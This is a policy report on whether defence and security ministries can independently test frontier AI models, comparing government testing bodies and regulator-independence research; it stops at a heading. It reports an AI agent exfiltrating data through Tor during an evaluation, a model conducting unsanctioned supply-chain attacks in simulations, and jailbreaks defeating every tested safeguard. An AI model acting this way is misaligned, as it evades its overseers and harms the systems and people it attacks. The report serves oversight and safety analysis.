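# Can AI safety units inside defence and security ministries provide independent oversight of frontier models?

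## Which government bodies test frontier models, and what do they do?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 they include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Several governments have small expert bodies that examine these models. The two best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The US centre was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026.

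Both bodies are civilian. Defence and intelligence organisations also test models, and they buy and use them too. In November 2026 two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of reviewing powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA is a signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency within the defence department. Whether such an agency can judge the models independently depends partly on what a test involves and what the tester may do with the result.

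An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Anyone can evaluate a model that is already on sale, but testing one before its developer releases it requires pre-deployment access. Governor Kathy Hochul launched a New York State testing programme without this access in November 2026. The programme has more than 80 scientists and uses the computers of a $500 million public-private partnership. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that it can study only what companies disclose publicly. A state law will require large developers to publish more from January 2027, but it will not give the state's researchers access to unreleased models.

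Oversight involves more than evaluation. An overseer examines a model, or how someone handles it, reaches a judgement, and has some means of giving that judgement consequences. A laboratory that produces accurate results nobody uses has done only the first part.

### From "safety" to "security"

The institutes date from the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain turned a taskforce set up earlier that year into an AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own the same week. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed in 2024. The American institute depended on voluntary cooperation from the start. Under President Biden, leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it.

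Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons development and cyber-attacks, not on bias or free speech. Four months later the Trump administration renamed the American body, now CAISI, replacing "safety" with "standards and innovation" rather than "security", which fits an administration that wanted a light touch on industry. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes that change as a pivot away from safety, and in May 2026 the centre's consortium of about 280 outside organisations dropped the word from its name too. Both governments narrowed the list of harms their institutes would address. CAISI described its subject as "demonstrable risks", according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*.

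Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) continued its testing programme after its name changed. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which the science department (DSIT) published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests in fields including cyber, chemistry and biology, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Much of that work began under the old name.

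### The course of an evaluation

In Britain and the United States, an evaluation starts with the developer's consent. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI; it was already working with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements cover tests before and after release, as well as joint research, and they allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and their agencies give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials who specialise in AI and national security. Security agencies can therefore be involved in the testing even though CAISI is a civilian body. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

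A company's consent may not be enough for a government body to test its models. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States from using the newest American models during 2026, and AISI resumed work on them only in the autumn, with Gemini 4 Argon among the first.

The developer next supplies a copy of the model, which often differs from the commercial product. Commercial models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters called classifiers screen their inputs and outputs. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with these safeguards reduced or removed. AISI, as a trusted partner, can switch off the classifiers for cyber misuse, and it gives models access to the open internet, as a capable human attacker would have. Testers need the safeguards reduced because a refusal to write an exploit doesn't show whether the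 model could write one, and an attacker who got around the filters would have its full capability.

This means the results describe what a model is capable of rather than what an ordinary customer can get out of it, a limit that AISI acknowledges. It also makes the tests hazardous. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. An AI agent was sending the data during a cyber evaluation. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and by October AISI had reported changes to the security of its tests, with more work to come.

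AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is typical of its cyber testing. It includes 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), breaking cryptography and finding unknown flaws. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert tasks on average. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, passed 52.4%. Narrow tasks don't show whether a model can combine its skills, so AISI also uses ranges, which are simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step intrusion into a company's systems. GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in only two of ten attempts, but a user can rerun a failed attack as often as they like.

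Biology and chemistry need other methods, because making a weapon to test a model would be too dangerous. On AISI's tests of scientific knowledge, models now outperform PhD-level researchers. AISI has also found that help from a model lets people without training succeed at laboratory work they would once have failed. The second result matters more for judging misuse, since a novice can look up facts and still fail at the lab work.

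Loss of control is the hardest of these risks to test for. Evaluators look for the abilities that a model would need to act on its own against its users' wishes, and for signs that it does so. In December 2025 DSIT could report that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, only early signs of the relevant abilities. That reassurance lasted less than a year. Besides the July incident, AISI reported on 28 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out supply-chain attacks that nobody had sanctioned, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or suppliers that they trust.)

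Testers need to leave a model's filters on when they test its safeguards. AISI's specialists try to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's rules. The time they needed rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, but they still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

Government testers report their findings to the developer, which decides what to do. CAISI describes the result as "voluntary product improvements", and British ministers talk of finding and fixing weaknesses before a model is in wide use. Companies also run evaluations in parallel and draw their own conclusions. For example, OpenAI judged that Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in the company's own rules, and chose the extra protections for its release.

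The last step, publishing the results, is optional. AISI published its results on GPT-5.5 and Astra. Its American counterpart has stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### Four levels of power

A testing body may have the power to measure, publish, recommend or block. Measuring takes skilled staff and access to the models. Publishing, in any strong sense, requires the ability to make results public without anyone else's permission. Recommending means telling a developer or minister what should happen, with enough standing that they have to listen. Blocking means stopping a release, delaying it or attaching conditions to it.

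Nearly all of these bodies can test models, but developers and governments set the terms. Their ability to publish is less secure, as the lack of American publication shows. Even in Britain, people above AISI can decide what is published. In late November 2026, AISI's directors briefed the Prime Minister on the growing risks of AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* shows that the letter became public because the Prime Minister asked AISI to publish it. The letter is therefore a weaker test of AISI's power to publish than one that embarrassed him would have been.

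The same letter shows that AISI can come close to recommending policy. The government had presented the Trends Report as a work of measurement that was not meant to make policy recommendations. A year later, the directors told the Prime Minister that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The day after the date on the letter, he took the warning to a parliamentary committee and announced that he would seek an international agreement. AISI had real influence in this case, but it depended on the Prime Minister's willingness to listen.

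Neither the British nor the American institute can block a release. Executive Order 14409, the US order of June 2026 on advanced AI, sets up voluntary access of up to 30 days and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The November bill, which is still in committee, would require developers to submit their models to the NSA and generally to carry out its recommendations before release. A developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension.

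The European Union is the exception, because its AI Act of 2024 empowers the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, to evaluate general-purpose models. The Commission can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the company if it does not comply. These powers apply to models on the market, and companies do not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

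Elsewhere, the bodies that test models cannot block them, so a test finding leads to a block only if a developer or another part of government chooses to act on it. Developers can stop their own models, and OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation (a check for behaviour that departs from what the model's developers intend) that can block a model even from internal use. Other parts of government also have some power to stop a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon.

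### Which ministries count, and who sits where

"Defence or security ministry" here covers defence ministries, intelligence agencies, the authorities in charge of nuclear weapons (in the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration within the Energy Department), and central security secretariats, which coordinate national security for a president or prime minister. France's SGDSN, the general secretariat for defence and national security, is a clear example of a secretariat. Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* explains that the SGDSN oversees the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, and prepares the meetings of the defence council, where the president and senior ministers settle matters such as nuclear deterrence and intelligence.

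The French institute, INESIA, is partly inside this group. The SGDSN steers it together with the directorate-general for enterprise, a civilian arm of the economy ministry. INESIA also has weaker access than AISI or CAISSI. According to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA*, outsiders generally have to rely on developers' own assessments of the gravest risks, such as offensive cyber operations and biological or nuclear threats. Under its plan for 2026 and 2027, INESIA aims to build a counterweight to those assessments.

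| Body | Host in late 2026 | Founded | Main task | Source of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Cabinet Office | 2023 | Tests of cyber, chemical, biological and loss-of-control risks, and of safeguards | Voluntary cooperation by developers |
| CAISSI (US) | Commerce Department | 2023 | Tests of commercial models for national-security risks | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| NSA (US) | Defence department | 1952 | Signals intelligence and cybersecurity; tests of models' cyber capabilities | Voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 |
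| AI Office (EU) | European Commission | 2024 | Supervision of general-purpose models | Legal powers under the AI Act |
| INESIA (France) | SGDSN and directorate-general for enterprise, jointly | 2025 | Evaluation methods; technical support for regulators | Members' own research; developers' accounts for the gravest risks |
| New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research | Binghamton University | 2026 | Tests and evidence for state officials | Companies' public disclosures |

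AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke that department up. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* assigns AISI to the Cabinet Office, where it shares a department with the officials responsible for AI strategy and for spreading AI through the civil service. AISI's website still carried the old department's name at the end of November, but the Cabinet Office had announced the institute's new vice-chair in September, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This report counts AISI as civilian because the Cabinet Office is not a defence or intelligence ministry.

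CAISSI formally remains in the Commerce Department. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cyber advisers, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news website The Information. In November, ABC News reported that, according to two former officials, staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no statute of its own to fix its place in government. A House committee had advanced a bill to give it one only in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

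## What makes a public body independent?

An independent public body is independent of a particular person or organisation, and it may depend heavily on another. Alexander Hamilton called the commissioners who settled the debts of the Revolutionary War "distinct and Independant" officers. The judges in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) argued over this example, and the majority concluded that he meant independent of the Treasury, not of the President.

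A body that tests frontier models may face pressure from four parties. The developer controls access to the model and would prefer that the tests find no problems. The procurement office may have already picked its supplier, and a bad result would delay the contract. The military or intelligence user wants the model's capabilities, including some that a tester might regard as dangerous, and may want to keep a flaw secret to exploit it. Ministers set the policy, pay for the testing and have to defend both in public.

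A body can be free from one of the four without being free from the others. AISI takes no orders from the armed forces, but it relies on developers for access and shares a department with officials who promote AI. The NSA doesn't depend on the AI industry for its budget, but it belongs to the defence department and has its own uses for the models. According to *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010), Britain's Financial Services Authority, which supervised banks until 2013, was independent of ministers both on paper and in practice, but critics still blamed it for being too lenient with financial firms before the 2008 crisis.

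The political scientists Gilardi and Maggetti also report that regulators with little independence from politicians tend to have a lot from the companies they regulate, and vice versa, because a regulator can't serve both. This favours a unit inside a defence ministry, which an AI company would find hard to influence, only if the ministry and the company want different things. A ministry that relies on a company's model may want the same test result as the company.

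### Independence on paper

Formal independence is the autonomy that law and written rules give a body. *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (Gilardi, 2002) measures it with 21 indicators, adapting a method that economists had developed for central banks. The indicators cover the head of the agency (six), its management board (six), its relationship with government and parliament (four), its finances and organisation (four), and its regulatory powers (one).

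Each indicator gets a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more independence. For example, a head whose term lasts more than eight years scores 1.00, and a head with a five-year term scores 0.60. A head who cannot be dismissed scores 1.00, one who can be dismissed only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.67, and one whom the appointer can dismiss at will scores 0.00. Gilardi averaged the indicators within each of five groups, then averaged the five group scores. Among the 33 regulators he scored in seven countries, the energy regulators of Belgium and Italy scored highest, at 0.75. Sectors that a ministry regulated directly got 0.00.

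Suppose a defence ministry creates a Model Assurance Office to test frontier models. The office and its rules are invented, but the scores follow Gilardi's scheme.

| Group | Invented rules and their scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Five-year term (0.60); one minister appoints (0.00) and can dismiss at will (0.00); other government posts only with permission (0.50); renewable once (0.50); no formal requirement of independence (0.00) | 1.60 ÷ 6 = 0.27 |
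| Board | Four-year terms (0.40); the cabinet appoints (0.25); dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.67); no rule on other posts (0.00); renewable without limit (0.00); independence required (1.00) | 2.32 ÷ 6 = 0.39 |
| Government and parliament | The law states that the office is independent (1.00); the minister must approve its annual report (0.33); parliament gets the report for information (0.67); the government can overturn any decision (0.00) | 2.00 ÷ 4 = 0.50 |
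| Finances and organisation | Government funding (0.00); government control of the budget (0.00); shared control of internal organisation (0.50) and of personnel (0.50) | 1.00 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| Powers | Advice only (0.00) | 0.00 |

The invented office's mean score across the five groups is 0.28. In the larger European sample that Gilardi and Maggetti chart, the median is 0.46 and a quarter of regulators score 0.29 or less, so the office would be in the bottom quarter.

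Small changes to the law show a weakness in the scoring. If the law barred the head's dismissal, the total would rise only to 0.31, because dismissal is one of six indicators in its group. If the law instead gave the office sole authority over frontier models, the total would rise to 0.48, above the median, even though the minister could still dismiss the head at will. Gilardi conceded that any way of combining the groups is arbitrary and chose equal weights for simplicity.

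Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, objected to the weights and also argued that Gilardi had ranked some of the possible answers without good reason and had treated ranks as measured distances. They regarded an agency's powers as separate from its independence. Using a statistical model that infers a hidden quality from the way the answers vary together, they found that four indicators didn't fit and dropped them, including exclusive authority and the method of appointing the head.

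These objections weaken the case for using the index to rank public bodies more than the case for using it as a checklist. Knowing that a minister can dismiss a body's head at will is useful, however much weight that fact should carry in an average score.

### Independence in practice

A body is independent in practice to the extent that it acts without direction from those with a stake in its findings. *De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) compared this with formal independence in 16 Western European agencies. The evidence on independence in practice included how often people moved between the agency and politics or industry, how often the agency was in contact with politicians or industry, whether appointments were partisan, and how much outsiders influenced the agency's budget and decisions.

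He used fuzzy-set analysis, which scores from 0 to 1 how far each agency fits a category such as "independent in practice". He then looked for necessary conditions, without which the outcome doesn't occur, and sufficient conditions, which always produce it. Formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper. Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator had strong formal protection but didn't seem as independent in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti fitted a line through the 16 cases and found that a one-point increase in formal independence went with a 0.37-point increase in practical independence. The standard error was 0.43, larger than the estimate, and formal independence accounted for only 5% of the variation.

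This is partly because no statute can foresee every request, phone call or budget negotiation, so politicians and officials fill the gaps by habit. Maggetti found that agencies were more independent of politicians if they were older, or if they had formal protection and several parties or institutions had to agree to any change in policy. Agencies active in European networks of regulators were more independent of industry, since their foreign colleagues gave them expertise and allies.

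Hanretty and Koop, however, used a larger sample and found that formal independence in law was an important predictor of independence in practice, along with the strength of the rule of law and the number of political actors who could veto a change. They measured independence in practice using the tenure of 321 chief executives at 87 European agencies. An agency counted as less independent if its heads changed often or tended to leave within six months of a change of government. In Greece, for example, a new government replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator in 2004.

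The two results are compatible. Sixteen cases are too few to rule out a substantial effect, and the survival of chief executives is only one part of independence, probably the part that tenure rules affect most directly. Hanretty and Koop answer that few of their formal indicators concern appointment and dismissal. The studies suggest that written protection makes independence more likely but does not guarantee it, so it makes sense to check both an agency's rules and its record.

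A public body's independence can also weaken over time. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni and Thatcher, 2022) describes European politicians who politicised regulators after giving them independence. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) says that agencies face pressure at several points in their life, and that their ability to act independently depends largely on how they attract, keep and motivate staff. Staffing is a serious practical problem for an AI testing body because it has to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies it tests.

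Independence also does not guarantee good results, since an independent tester with poor methods would still produce poor tests. The LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) reports that the independence of national competition authorities had no significant effect on inflation or foreign investment. Competition authorities have only a distant influence on those outcomes, but the Financial Services Authority's record illustrates the same point.

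### Capture and conflicting goals

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form in 1971. Companies have more at stake in a regulator's decisions than any single member of the public, and they have the money, information and jobs with which to influence them. Capture does not require bribery. A regulator can come to see problems as the companies do because they supply most of its information.

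Gilardi and Maggetti found that European regulators were not systematically captured or under political control. Thatcher, in *Regulation after delegation*, considered them well insulated from party politics but found more mixed evidence of their independence from business. AI testers are more exposed to industry influence than most regulators because they need the developer's cooperation to begin testing.

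Inside a ministry, the people with a stake in a test's result can also include the tester's colleagues. If a defence department buys a model, the officers who want it may sit on the committee that sets the tester's budget. Governments sometimes punish watchdogs that threaten their interests. Hanretty and Koop describe how Portugal declined to reappoint Abel Mateus, the chairman of its competition authority, after he quarrelled with ministers over tough measures against formerly state-owned utilities. They don't claim that every such case proves a lack of independence, and Mateus had also lost the president's support.

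A dual mandate gives one organisation conflicting duties, to promote or use a technology and to police its risks. Even officials with no wish to please industry then face an incentive problem. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when people have several tasks and are rewarded for the ones that are easy to measure, they neglect the rest. In 2009 the legal scholar Eric Biber applied this reasoning to American agencies with several goals, arguing that they tend to sacrifice secondary goals that are hard to measure and conflict with the main one. Safety testing in a defence ministry can suffer in this way, because everyone can see when a system is delayed but not when testing has prevented an accident.

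Separation is the usual remedy. The US Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, in 1974.

There is a good case for keeping the goals together, though. One organisation can weigh the benefit of using a model against the danger, with full information about each. If separate organisations test and use the model, both have reasons to exaggerate. The tester takes the blame for accidents but not for lost opportunities, so it may be too cautious, while the user may hide problems from a tester that can only cause trouble. Somebody above them then has to settle the dispute with less knowledge than either. Putting one official in charge also lets the public know whom to blame. In American constitutional law, the majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* made a related argument, repeating an earlier warning that "The diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion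 of accountability".

This argument is strongest when the same official will suffer the consequences of both kinds of error and outsiders can see how that official made the choice. Neither condition is guaranteed in a ministry that can classify its tests and accidents. Combined financial supervision is also a discouraging precedent. Gilardi and Maggetti concluded that, at large supervisors such as the Financial Services Authority, the problems caused by unclear objectives seemed to outweigh the efficiency gains. This evidence is limited, because the United States divided supervision among several agencies and suffered the same financial crisis.

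A ministry could let the official who wants to deploy a model make the final decision, but require a tester outside that official's control to document the risks first. This would keep most of the advantage of a single decision-maker and leave a record that someone else could examine later.

### Seven tests

The research on regulators covers most of what a testing body needs to be independent. Gilardi's indicators cover law, leadership, money and reporting. The OECD's emphasis on staff is a reason to look at hiring and pay as well as the budget. Capture and the dual mandate are reasons to look separately at buyers and users, whom Gilardi's index largely leaves out. Its nearest indicators concern whether the agency's leaders hold other government posts. The index also has no indicator for access to what is being examined, because energy and telecoms regulators normally have legal powers to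 demand information, which most AI testers lack.

The following list is this report's own.

| Test | Question | Documents that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Does a statute create the body and define its task, or can a minister abolish or move it by order? | Founding law, executive orders |
| Security of the head's post | How long is the term, and who can dismiss the head for what reasons? | Appointment rules, contracts |
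| Budget and staff | Who decides how much the body spends, whom it hires and where its staff work? | Budgets, personnel rules |
| Separation from buyers and users | Does anyone who directs the body also answer for buying, using or promoting the models? | Organisation charts, job descriptions |
| Right of access | Can the body demand a model and its records, or does it need the owner's consent? | Statutes, testing agreements |
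| Freedom to report | Who must approve a finding before parliament, an outside overseer or the public can read it? | Publication and classification rules |
| Power to trigger action | What must someone do, and by when, after an adverse finding? | Statutes, procurement and release rules |

Hanretty and Koop would rightly say that access and the power to trigger action measure what a body can do, not how independent it is. Both are on the list because this report covers oversight as well as independence.

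The answers describe the rules, so an assessment also has to look at what the body has done in practice. Useful evidence includes whether a head left soon after a dispute, whether staff moved to a developer they had tested, and whether a finding that embarrassed the body's own minister was still published. A lack of conflict is harder to interpret, because a body that has never clashed with its ministry may be controlled by it or may have had no reason to clash.

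### How much independence is reasonable?

An agency inside the executive can never be wholly independent of it. Somebody in government has to appoint its first head, and parliament has to approve its budget. Even if a statute protects the agency, a later legislature can repeal it. Gilardi and Maggetti therefore treat independence as a matter of degree.

American law now allows public bodies less independence from the President than it used to. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection and competition agency, without giving a reason. A statute had allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The 6–3 decision overruled a precedent from 1935, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal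 Protections* (2026). The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive powers when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and that the President must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises such powers.

The majority expressly left some questions open. It distinguished executive power from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which an earlier decision had treated as an aid to Congress. It also set the Federal Reserve apart. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that, on the same day, the court held that the administration had wrongly denied a Federal Reserve official the chance to argue her case before her dismissal.

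An American testing body would probably have to trade off two of the tests of independence, the power to act and protection from dismissal. If Congress gives the body power to block a model's release, the President must almost certainly be able to dismiss its head at will. If the body only investigates and reports, Congress may be able to protect its head, particularly by placing the body in the legislative branch, but someone else would have to act on its findings. Britain has no equivalent constitutional bar, so Parliament can protect an official's tenure by statute.

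The majority also doubted that removing presidential control makes an agency neutral, because in its view the agency often becomes more obedient to Congress instead. The dissenting judges replied that independence had been central to Congress's purpose in creating such commissions. For oversight of a defence ministry's models, though, some dependence on the legislature could be an advantage, because legislators don't buy or operate them.

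Holding AI testers to the standard of a central bank would be unfair. In Gilardi and Maggetti's data, food safety and environmental regulators have less formal independence than those for energy, telecoms and finance. Many food safety and environmental regulators still do useful work. Ministers can reasonably choose a testing body's priorities, set its overall budget and decide to use a model despite the body's warnings. But they should not be able to alter a finding, keep it from everyone outside their own chain of command, or punish the people who made it.

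## Why give the work to a defence or security ministry?

In the spring of 2026, several American officials wanted to give defence and intelligence agencies a larger role in AI testing. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, proposed a testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, according to Uren's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (2026). His office also discussed having the Pentagon lead safety tests of the AI that federal, state and local governments deploy, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The argument for such plans is that security agencies have assets that civilian institutes mostly lack.

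### What security agencies bring

The most obvious advantage of these ministries is their secret knowledge of threats. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a common make of router. A civilian tester can record the flaw and estimate how hard it was to find. The NSA may also know that military networks rely on the router, or that a foreign intelligence service has used the same flaw for a year, and either fact would change how dangerous the result is. Some tests can't be run at all without secret information. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that it is hard for anyone but a government to measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it, as Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’*.

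Anyone checking a model's answer about a warhead has to know the correct answer. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, and officials can't lawfully share it with people who lack clearance. A civilian institute could therefore hire excellent physicists and still have nobody who was allowed to check the model's answers.

Another reason is that security agencies already have rooms, computer networks and staff cleared for secret material. If a test question is itself secret, an evaluator can't type it into a model running on the developer's ordinary servers. According to MeriTalk, Josh Gottheimer, one of the two sponsors of the November bill on NSA reviews, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace the government.

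Security agencies also know a lot about the people who might misuse a model. An agency that watches foreign hackers can compare the model's skills with theirs. If a hostile intelligence service can already write an exploit in a day, a model that does the same would help that service little, but it might help a criminal gang a great deal.

Defence and security ministries also have more money. In August 2026 CAISI had about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, which would be a minor item in the budget of an agency the size of the NSA.

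A crisis may leave a government only hours to decide. If an AI agent were spreading through hospital networks, somebody would have to find out what it was doing, warn allies and get an order from the head of government. Defence and intelligence agencies have operations centres and secure communications for this kind of work, while an institute with 30 staff would struggle to keep anyone on call.

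### The nuclear classifier

The weapons argument has already been tried in practice at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which has worked with Anthropic since April 2024. Its staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attacking each model to see whether it would give dangerous help. The work took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

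After a year of red-teaming, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic then used it to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear subjects.

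NNSA had to keep its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could show the other everything needed for a test. Anthropic instead used NNSA's examples to generate artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran the classifier on them and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. They repeated this process to improve the classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms on the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

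These figures imply that about 73% of the test set consisted of weapons prompts. All the errors were missed weapons prompts, and the classifier missed 5.2% of those, which was 3.8% of the whole set (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73). In real use, nuclear conversations of any kind are rare, and most of them are presumably innocent.

The difference matters most for false alarms. A set of about 300 prompts would have included only about 80 benign ones. Zero false alarms in 80 attempts is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as 3.7%. If 100 of 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects were dangerous, the classifier would catch about 95 of them. If it also flagged 1% of the harmless conversations, it would raise 999 false alarms, roughly ten for every real catch.

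Anthropic saw false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news, and a second system that reviews flagged conversations together cleared them. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but Anthropic gave no error rate for live use, and neither result shows how well the classifier would work against somebody trying to avoid it.

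Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and calls the project "security theater". She argues that if Claude's training data contained no nuclear secrets, the model can't reveal any and the classifier is unnecessary. Her objection answers the fear of leaked secrets better than it answers the possibility that a model could help someone piece together public information. A classifier can also identify people who seek such help even when the model can't provide it. Anthropic's account of the project omits how much help NNSA's red-teamers got from Claude, which would help considerably to settle the argument.

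This trial supports a narrower version of the weapons premise. NNSA supplied knowledge that nobody else could lawfully have supplied, without taking charge of Anthropic's other tests. Anthropic built the classifier and runs it. A civilian institute could presumably work with NNSA in the same way.

### Borrowing from the security agencies

The United States set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce for this purpose in November 2024. It brings together specialists from several agencies, and the Commerce Department's testing centre chairs it. Its founding members included the Pentagon's AI office, the NSA, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, from the centre's parent body, the National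 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

Members contribute experts and equipment, and they develop tests and red-team together in fields including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber and conventional military capabilities. A civilian chair can therefore ask a weapons laboratory about weapons and the NSA about hacking without employing its own experts in either field.

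CAISI's May 2026 agreements with developers cover testing in secure rooms. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments". CAISI wrote more cautiously that the agreements "support testing in classified environments". This shows that the companies consented to classified tests, but not that CAISI had run any.

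Secure computing isn't exclusive to the security agencies. After partnering with the intelligence community in 2013, Amazon built much of the secure infrastructure that houses the community's classified data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). With the right approvals, a civilian institute could rent the same kind of service.

AI companies also know about adversaries, which weakens the case for giving the work to a security ministry. Uren describes a Google report on state-sponsored and criminal groups that register accounts automatically and route their traffic through relays to use the best commercial models anonymously. Google could see this because it runs the services these groups abuse. A tester would want to hear from both an intelligence agency, which may know who the attackers are, and the company, which knows what they asked its model to do.

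Money is the weakest part of the case for using a defence or security ministry, since governments decide how much to give each body. The American and British centres are both civilian, yet the American budget is about an eighth of the British one, according to El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*. A large defence budget wouldn't guarantee much for AI testing, because testing would compete with ships and satellites for funds.

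Civilian ministries can also have authority in a crisis. The export ban that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models in 2026 came from the Commerce Department, after officials became concerned that users could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the government had overreacted and that its actions lacked a basis in technical facts. The Commerce Department had the legal power to act quickly. The dispute was about the evidence, so good testing by any ministry would have helped.

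Borrowing experts does have a serious weakness, because other agencies can stop lending them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that CAISI's job of coordinating other agencies has no basis in statute. During 2026 the White House told CAISI to stay out of interagency meetings, according to Gold's sources. CAISI can make little use of the taskforce it chairs if it can't meet the members. The security agencies can also keep their best people for their own work. A unit inside a security ministry would have the real advantage of working alongside some of these experts, although it would still have to borrow from other agencies.

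### Who favours which host

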